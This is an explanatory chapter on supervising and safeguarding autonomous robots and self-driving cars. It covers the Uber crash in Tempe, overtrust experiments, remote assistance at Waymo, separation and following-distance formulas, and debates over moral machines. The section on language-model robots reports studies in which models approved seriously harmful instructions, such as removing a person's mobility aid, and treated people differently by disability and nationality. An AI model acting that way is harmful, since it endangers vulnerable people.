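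A slow take-over is not always dangerous. Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. Several studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered too violently. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect trouble further ahead. They would also ban handheld activities wherever a take-over could be urgent.

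These figures probably overstate how well people supervise. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and if one driver in a hundred takes eight seconds, that driver's car will travel about 230 metres in that time. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Only five of the studies used a real car. Many participants had to take over several times in one session, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without doing so.

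Of the 520 averages, 486 come from conditions in which the car alerted the driver to take over. A car can give this alert only if its software detects a problem. If the software misinterprets the scene, the driver gets no alert and has to notice the mistake herself.

### Following a robot that has made mistakes

A person who has time to overrule a machine may still not do so. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 test of this, in which Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a mock fire. They asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

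While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. According to Robinette, all of them followed its instructions, however badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

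This is striking evidence of overtrust, meaning more trust in a machine than its reliability warrants, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers suggested, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that participants may have realised they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Alan Wagner, who worked on the study, has since argued that researchers cannot assume laboratory results show how people would react in a real emergency. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, he calls for experiments in realistic settings with robots operating as they would in a fire. We therefore cannot infer from the 2016 result what proportion of people would follow a faulty robot out of a burning building, but it does show that people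 do not always disregard a robot they saw fail an hour or even a few minutes earlier.

*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people respond when a family's healthcare robot contradicts what a person remembers. Participants were more likely to trust the robot's recommendation than human memory, which may be sensible, since people forget things. More worryingly, many were still likely to follow the robot when they suspected that it had malfunctioned or been tampered with. This happened whether the robot's communication was high or low in transparency, so explaining more does not reliably prevent it. The study suggests that people find it easier to accept an instruction than to question it, and that this tendency may grow as they come to depend on a robot at home.

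A deployer can make it easier for people to disagree with a robot. Suppose a robot tells an elderly man that he has not taken his evening pill, but he thinks he has. If he can only obey or ignore it, he must decide which of them is wrong. A pill box with a compartment for each day would let him check, and a pharmacist's telephone number would give him someone else to ask. A supervisor likewise needs some evidence about the robot from an independent source.

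### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez. The following timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

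| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph. | Looks down towards the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. | Looking down. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. | Looking down. |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. | Looking down. |
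| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency but holds back from braking for one second. No alarm sounds. | Looks up about a second before impact. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually. | Looking at the road. |
| 0.02 | The automated system disengages, at 39 mph. | Turns the steering wheel. |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

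Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent a collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently rather than braking hard to reduce the force of impact, leaving the emergency to the supervisor. At about 40 mph, an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact gave Vasquez less than four metres in which to react.

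An alarm when the software identified the emergency would not have helped much, because it would have given the supervisor only 1.2 seconds, less than half the average take-over time. An alarm at first detection would have given her 5.6 seconds, probably enough to stop. But at that point the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle that was not in the car's path. If it sounded an alarm for every such object, supervisors would hear alarms constantly and soon learn to ignore them. Bainbridge thought an automatic response was essential for failures this fast.

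Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. The NTSB nevertheless found that Uber had increased the risk by disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them.

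Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

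It also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a machine less carefully because it usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake throughout. The company had cameras that could show whether supervisors did this, but rarely checked the recordings. It had also cut the number of supervisors in each car from two to one, which left nobody to notice that Vasquez was looking down. A few months before the crash, Uber had rewarded her for her performance, which it judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

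After the crash, Uber restored the second supervisor, began monitoring supervisors' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving. These measures were evidently feasible, so their absence on the night Herzberg died is harder to excuse.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board voted 3–0 to name the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak regulation of testing and the decision by the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

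Only the vehicle's operator, Vasquez, was prosecuted. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

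### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the automation had given them a confusing picture of what was happening.

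The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Vasquez had more control than Elish's term suggests, because she could have watched the road and braked. She had accepted a duty to do so, and a stranger died when she failed. Uber's failings do not excuse hers, and under Miller's Rules Uber also remains responsible. The term fits the unequal consequences better. Uber's managers knew, or should have known, that people become complacent, and they had months to address it. Vasquez had a few seconds, after a long series of decisions by others, and she alone faced a criminal charge.

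A moral crumple zone can also weaken the incentive to improve a system, because a company that expects the supervisor to be blamed has less reason to pay for a second supervisor or better alarms. A deployer can check for this problem in advance by asking what the supervisor could do in the most likely emergency. Suppose a hospital makes one porter responsible for five carrier robots while he also moves patients. If a robot can reach a person two seconds after going wrong, and the porter is usually in another corridor, his supervision offers almost no protection against that accident, and naming him as the responsible person in the hospital's procedures would only change who gets blamed.

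### Meaningful human control

A person can be in the driving seat without having much control, so some philosophers have tried to say what real control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio, who later distinguished the four responsibility gaps with Mecacci, and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

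- **Tracking:** the system, including its human parts, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it.

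Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. A lift that stops when something blocks its doors satisfies tracking fairly well, although no one is operating it. Conversely, a person may press a button every time a machine acts and still lack meaningful control if she does not know what the button will do.

The system in Tempe failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably thought that avoiding a pedestrian's death mattered more than avoiding an unnecessary stop. But the software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it delayed braking for the sake of a smooth ride even when a collision was imminent. Vasquez was supposed to intervene when the software failed to respond, but Uber had done little to make sure that she could be relied on to do so.

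Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. Vasquez knew that she had to watch the road, and the NTSB ruled out inadequate knowledge of the system as a factor. Uber's engineers knew about the braking delay but relied on the supervisor's attention. Managers could have put these facts together by asking how often supervisors looked away and what the car would do when they did. If no one did, no one had the understanding that tracing requires, although several people could and should have had it.

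The main criticism of this account is that the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. A passenger wants a smooth journey, a pedestrian wants the car to brake at the slightest doubt, and the driver behind does not want it to stop suddenly. Tempe looks like an easy case because we know Herzberg was there. When designers set the threshold for emergency braking, they have to weigh a rare death against many needless stops, some of which may also cause injuries. The requirement that the car respond to the relevant reasons does not settle where the threshold should be. There is also no agreed way to measure how well a system tracks reasons, so a regulator could not easily test for it.

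Given these objections, the two conditions cannot replace a decision about acceptable risk, but they are still useful for finding flaws in an arrangement. Before deployment, a company can be asked which reasons its system ignores, who should make up for that, and whether that person has the time and knowledge to do it.

### Remote assistance

Driverless taxis have no supervisor on board. When the software cannot work out how to proceed, for example because a lorry is blocking the lane, it sends a request to an assistant in an office, who looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. At Waymo, the largest American operator, the software still does the driving. This arrangement avoids part of the problem in Tempe, since nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours or take the wheel within seconds. But it helps only with problems that the software detects,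 and a car waiting for an answer may be blocking traffic.

One assistant can serve many cars. In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Whether this is enough depends on how often cars request help, how long each request takes to handle and, above all, whether many requests arrive at once.

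Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 3,000 cars makes one request every two hours and each request takes a minute to resolve. The fleet then makes 1,500 requests an hour, or 25 a minute, so on average 25 assistants are busy. Requests arrive irregularly, so the company needs some spare staff, but about 35 assistants could answer nearly all of them immediately. On these assumptions, 70 assistants looks like more than enough.

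Now suppose that something stops 800 cars in one city at the same moment. The other 2,200 cars still need about 18 assistants, which leaves 52 for the emergency:

800 requests ÷ 52 per minute ≈ 15 minutes

The last car waits a quarter of an hour. If the confusion makes each request take three minutes instead of one, the last car waits about 46 minutes. To answer all 800 requests within two minutes, even at a minute each, the company would need about 400 assistants for that city alone, plus the 18 for everyone else. This is six times as many as it has on duty, and nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

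On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting too long for an answer.

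Each request was reasonable by itself. An extra check at an unfamiliar junction takes little of an assistant's time when one car asks for it, and engineers who tested cars one at a time might have seen nothing wrong. The trouble arose because a shared cause made many cars need the same small pool of assistants at the same time. The average number of cars per assistant is therefore a poor guide to how a fleet will cope with such an event. A city deciding whether to allow a larger fleet would learn more by asking how many cars a power cut, flood or mobile network failure could stop at once, and how long the last of them would block the road. A network failure would be especially awkward because the cars might be unable to reach the assistants and would have to make a fallback stop without advice.

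After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, and it is cheaper and probably more effective than hiring hundreds of assistants for rare emergencies. But the cars will also cross some junctions without a human check that Waymo previously thought worthwhile, so the company needs good evidence that its software can manage without it.

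## Safeguards built into the robot

Some failures develop faster than any supervisor can react, so the robot itself has to protect against them. Engineers can build in safeguards ranging from a minimum distance between a robot arm and a worker to software that weighs moral considerations. Every safeguard relies on assumptions about the robot's surroundings, and someone has to check those assumptions whenever the surroundings change.

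### Keeping clear of people

A factory can take down the fence around a welding arm if the arm reliably stops before anyone reaches it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring, and ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes rules for it. Power and force limiting, another common method, allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit someone. To avoid contact altogether, the robot has to keep at least this far away:

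minimum distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's stopping distance + margins for error

The person may keep walking until the robot is completely still. If the system does not measure her speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves towards her at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes uniformly for 0.4 seconds:

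- The person walks for 0.5 seconds: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
- The robot keeps going while it reacts: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres.
- It brakes at an average of half its speed: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres.

The total is 1.1 metres before adding margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it.

Most of the 1.1 metres is the person's movement, so delays add substantially to the distance. If a camera system needs another 0.3 seconds to recognise her, she walks a further 0.48 metres and the robot travels a further 0.3 metres, which brings the total to almost 1.9 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the calculation must use worst-case times for the software and account for hardware faults.

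Published figures also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which the separation for the UR10e, an arm that can work beside people, is only 0.236 metres before adding the margins that depend on the sensor. The example assumes a speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres, but an arm that slowed uniformly from that speed in that time would travel 250 millimetres. The example's reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only two cycles of the arm's own control loop. A deployer who copied the result could leave far too little room.

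The formula also assumes that people walk. A child running at 3 metres per second would need 1.8 metres in the first example. A heavier load might also lengthen the robot's stopping distance. Marvel and Norcross (2016) explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that external systems built into the robot's work area do the monitoring. If a company moves the arm to another room, it may leave that part of the safeguard behind.

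Better prediction can reduce the distance a robot must keep from people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the robot and nearby people could reach, so the robot can keep working when someone is about 0.2 metres away. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's position, so they suit a workbench better than a corridor where people block the sensors' view of one another.

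Cautious safeguards can slow a robot enough for managers to notice. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard method with controllers that use a person's acceleration to predict how close the person will come during an emergency stop. The researchers replayed recorded human movements to a simulated arm for a little over four hours. Under the standard method, the arm completed 41 laps of its task and averaged 15% of its planned speed. With one predictive controller, it completed 994 laps but swerved far from its planned path to avoid the person. A second predictive controller kept the arm within a narrow tube around the path, which cut the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

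If a safeguard limits a robot arm to 4% of the work it could do, the factory will be tempted to switch the safeguard off, so a less obstructive one may protect people better in practice. However, the simulation used a recorded person, who could not react to the arm. Parma and colleagues acknowledge that swerving may confuse a real worker, who might step where the arm is about to go.

### Following another car

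A car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop other drivers from coming too close or hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore sets the more limited goal that a car should not cause an accident. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and they require a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

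The rule for following distance considers a bad but reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind accelerates until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The minimum gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car, *t* is the response time, *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, *b* is the least it will then brake, and *B* is the most the front car might brake.

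Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and will then brake at 5 or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8:

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, provided that neither car reverses and the front car brakes no harder than assumed. If the front car brakes harder than that, at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of about 34 metres. With a gap of only 29 metres, it will hit the stationary front car at about 7 metres per second (16 mph), even though its software has followed the rule exactly.

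The rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming a very high braking rate makes a collision less likely but leaves larger gaps, which other drivers may fill. In the extreme case, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and would need 54 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed braking values, and say these can vary with conditions such as rain and ice. This seems right, because the choice distributes risk between road users and is not purely technical.

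Checking such rules formally can introduce further assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) analyses cars travelling in the same direction separately from cars approaching head-on, and assumes that a car must stop completely before switching from one situation to the other. That is reasonable for a car changing into reverse. A proof about distances also depends on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly. In the Tempe crash, the car would have had little reliable information for applying a rule about how much room to leave a pedestrian.

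### An independent monitor

A following-distance rule is simple enough to check by hand. The software that plans a robot's route may include a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can verify that way. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture to work around this problem. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, while a simpler one, whose behaviour engineers can verify, stands by. A monitor switches control between the two.

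The monitor only has to check that the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over a moment later, not whether the complex controller's plan is a good one. Suppose a hospital carrier moves at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect a problem and switch controllers. The robot travels 0.3 metres during the switch and 0.75 metres while braking, so the monitor must act by the time the clear space ahead falls to 1.05 metres, or even a perfect backup controller will be unable to stop the robot in time.

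On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the same robot needs 1.8 metres to stop. A monitor that still relied on the dry-floor figure would let the robot hit an obstacle at about 1 metre per second. The verification is still mathematically correct, but it assumes a dry floor.

The monitor should also have its own source of information. If it uses the same sensor as the route planner, and that sensor misses the thin tubes of a walking frame, both will treat the corridor as clear. Volvo's emergency braking, which had its own radar, could have been a partly independent check in Tempe if it had been left on. An independent monitor protects people only if the deployer makes it compatible with the main system and leaves it running.

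Parma and colleagues use a gentler version of the same idea. Their controller adjusts the arm's commands just enough to satisfy the safety constraint. It replaces them entirely only if it can find no acceptable command, in which case it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is usually a sensible last resort for a robot arm bolted in place. But if the arm has pinned a worker's hand against a bench, stopping keeps the hand trapped, so the worker also needs a way to free the hand. A care robot that freezes while lifting someone leaves that person suspended. Aircraft cannot simply stop, and a small drone that lands wherever it loses radio contact may come down on a motorway.

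The safety of a driverless car's fallback stop depends on both where the car stops and how it gets there. The car may be much safer on a hard shoulder than in its lane, but reaching the shoulder requires steering, sensing and power, some of which may have just failed. Stopping can also harm people outside the car if the car blocks a level crossing or a fire engine. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi that had hit a pedestrian dragged her along the road while pulling over.

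Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor fault gives a car a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in each second of driving. A lay-by is 20 seconds away, and stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 100 chance that another vehicle will hit the car. Driving to the lay-by carries a risk of about 1 in 500, so it is five times safer than stopping in the lane. If the fault were ten times worse, driving there would carry a risk of about 1 in 50, and the car should stop where it is. On an empty road, stopping in the lane might be the better choice even with the milder fault.

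Designers need to give the robot several ways to stop and a way to choose among them. They also have to decide how much equipment must keep working after a failure. A second braking circuit or a separate battery costs money and is rarely needed, but without it a failure may leave the robot with only its worst way of stopping. The deployer has to check that the planned ways of stopping are available where the robot will operate, since a car designed to pull onto a hard shoulder cannot do so in a narrow tunnel without one.

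### Moral reasoning in the machine

Some decisions involve more than avoiding a collision. A care robot, for example, may have to choose between urging a patient to take her medicine and respecting her refusal. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues quote Wallach and Allen's view that ordinary product safety is not enough for such a machine, which must also be "cognisant", even if only metaphorically, of the harm it might do.

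The philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine that always pays out the right amount is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers made it behave honestly without giving it any representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral rules or values and applies them to new situations. The disagreement is about whether to build explicit agents, since hardly anyone objects to implicit ones.

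The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor for military robots, which would check a robot's intended actions against the laws of war and block those that the laws forbid. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a companion module that can tighten the governor's constraints, but not loosen them, in response to the results of earlier actions. The governor resembles an independent monitor, but the information it needs is much harder to get, because it must establish whether the people ahead are soldiers, civilians or, as in Sparrow's example, soldiers who have laid down their arms.

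Winfield and colleagues report that Arkin did not test his original proposal on real robots. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. In one, a robot listened to a patient talking with a healthcare adviser and could intervene if the patient shouted or got up to leave. It could also warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted badly to a medicine. In another project, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson asked five ethicists whether they agreed with their system's decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject, and was lowest on whether to accept a patient's decision about treatment. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the system does worst where human experts also disagree.

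In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all the usual reasons for building explicit ethical agents. Formosa and Ryan answer each objection. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies from eight researchers, who do not always agree with one another.

One supposed reason for building explicit ethical agents is that they are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. Fabio Fossa, one of the eight, objects that Corti is only an aid, and that automating the operator's whole job would also delegate any moral judgement it requires. Fossa is right about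 full automation, but people still choose whether to automate the job. Alan Winfield, another of the eight, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable.

The most important reason for building "moral" robots is to prevent harm. van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people already make machines safer by putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, and don't use chainsaws in nurseries. They think the word "moral" misleads the public if the aim is safety. Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when a machine could prevent harm but does nothing, when it must choose between the safety of different people, and when safety conflicts with another value. For example, a robot designed only for safety might keep pressing medicine on a patient who has the right to refuse it.

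This reply is good but incomplete, because Formosa and Ryan accept that a machine needs moral judgement only where passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A care robot can usually report a refusal to a nurse. A car about to crash cannot consult anyone, so Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of cars. They imagine one that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. But the car would have to count correctly in a fraction of a second, and if it is wrong, it may kill someone needlessly. Adam Poulsen, lead author of the replies, suggests a safer arrangement for a self-driving wheelchair. It could let an impatient user control its speed and direction, to respect his independence, but take control back whenever he was about to hit something.

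Wallach and Allen also argue for giving robots moral competence because designers cannot foresee everything a complex machine will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the machine works. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes moves its designers cannot predict, but it can do no harm on a Go board. Formosa and Ryan reply that confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave people elsewhere exposed to more dangerous human drivers. Their reply holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers outside those zones, which somebody has to demonstrate.

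The remaining reasons carry less weight in deciding what to put into service:

| Reason for building moral machines | Objection from van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Reply from Formosa and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| The public will trust them. | It is inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and also ask people to trust it. | Moral reasoning could increase or reduce trust, depending on how people design and use the machine. |
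| They can refuse immoral requests. | It is often unclear what counts as misuse. A car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking could trap a woman fleeing a violent partner. | A simple lock cannot consider her situation at all, while a moral machine might. |
| They will reason better than people. | Nobody has an agreed standard for "better", emotions may be essential to moral judgement, and people may lose moral skills they stop using. | A machine can weigh considerations in a split second when a person would act on instinct, and people can practise their moral skills elsewhere. |
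| Building them teaches us about morality. | Human moral psychology is too complex to learn about by programming ethical theories. | The Andersons say their program found a principle in experts' judgements that nobody had stated before. |

The example of the woman fleeing is a problem for both sides because neither car can account for her violent partner unless she can tell it about him, and the more sophisticated car must then assess whether what she says is true. The argument about learning may justify laboratory research, but it doesn't justify putting a moral machine in a care home.

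van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called such demands premature in 2019, because nobody had begun to develop explicit ethical agents commercially. Formosa and Ryan also concede that not every machine should be one, and that the context matters. The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. It concerns tasks that require moral judgement, leave no time for a person to decide, and are worth automating anyway. A deployer who proposes such a task should have to show that it meets all three conditions.

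### Robots directed by language models

Language models have made this dispute less hypothetical. A robot can now use one to interpret spoken requests and plan how to carry them out, and its developers can give the model written principles to apply. Such a robot comes close to Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent, but nobody has verified its reasoning the way engineers verify a braking controller.

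In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of tests described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues). They used real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate situations in which a robot might do something undesirable, and compared models' judgements with those of people. They also had software write "constitutions", sets of rules for a robot's behaviour, and revise them to deal with exceptions. The highest agreement with human judgements was 84.3%, using one of these generated constitutions, which did better than both human-written rules and no constitution at all.

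Written principles seem to help, but even with the best combination, the judgements differed from people's in about one case in six. The researchers chose situations that raise questions of safety, which many everyday actions do not, so this figure is not the share of robot actions that would hurt someone. A robot that judges a described scene correctly may also still miss the same danger while it is moving.

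*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of tests on several models. The first gave the models tasks that a robot might perform among people, such as deciding whom to trust or rescue, and varied the descriptions of those people. The second asked the models whether harmful instructions were acceptable and feasible for a robot to carry out. The models treated people differently according to characteristics such as disability and nationality. Every model approved at least one seriously harmful instruction, and some accepted taking away a person's mobility aid.

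Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its results do not show how often a current robot would accept such an instruction, but they still suggest what a deployer should test. A robot could take away a wheelchair while staying within every limit on speed and force, and leave the person who uses it unable to move around. To prevent this, the model would have to recognise why the wheelchair matters, or someone would have to forbid the robot to touch mobility aids and make sure it can identify them.

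### Which safeguards survive a change of place

Physical limits built into the robot, such as a cap on its speed, transfer best to new settings. A 60-kilogram carrier has about 68 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second, but only 7.5 joules, a ninth as much, at 0.5 metres per second. That reduction is the same in a factory, a hospital or a street, and does not depend on the robot recognising anyone. A slow robot can still unbalance a frail patient or block a kerb ramp.

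The formulas for separation and following distance hold anywhere because they describe how bodies move, but their results are correct only if the speeds, delays and braking rates used are right for the site. An independent monitor has the same weakness, though its assumptions are few enough for engineers to list and retest. If the hospital changes its floor covering, for example, someone can measure how quickly the carrier stops on it and update the monitor.

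Whether a robot should stop as its fallback has to be decided separately for each place, since stopping may be harmless in a car park and deadly on a level crossing. Moral reasoning, including a language model's judgement, is the safeguard that depends most on context, because the robot must understand what is happening as well as where things are. It may catch harms that no distance rule covers, so it is worth adding as an extra layer, but a deployer should not use it as a reason to remove a speed limit, a monitor or a fence.

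## Whether safety can be shown before deployment

A hospital or a transport regulator would like to know that a robot's safeguards work before anyone depends on them. Many engineers and statisticians think that nobody can know this in advance if the robot could kill people in public places. They reason as follows:

1. Such a robot is acceptable only if it very rarely causes serious harm.
2. Testing can confirm that a failure is very rare only if the robot runs for an enormous time or distance.
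3. Running it that much, in the conditions it will meet in service, amounts to deploying it.
4. Each change to its software or surroundings weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

If they are right, the people who first share a street with such a robot are taking part in a test of it.

The argument does not apply to every robot. A robot that moves sheets around a hospital laundry may bump into a trolley once a week, and its owner can measure that rate within a few months and probably tolerate it. Cars, aircraft and machines that lift people are different because a single failure can kill someone.

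### The distance a test would need

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. At the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their rate was no higher. The simplest case is a test in which nobody dies. If a car's death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of completing *n* miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). Testers who want confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r* need this chance to be no more than 1 − C. Otherwise a car with a rate of *r* could too easily have passed by luck. Solving for the distance gives

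n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. If one person died along the way, the same confidence would require about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for less severe outcomes and for more demanding questions:

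| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

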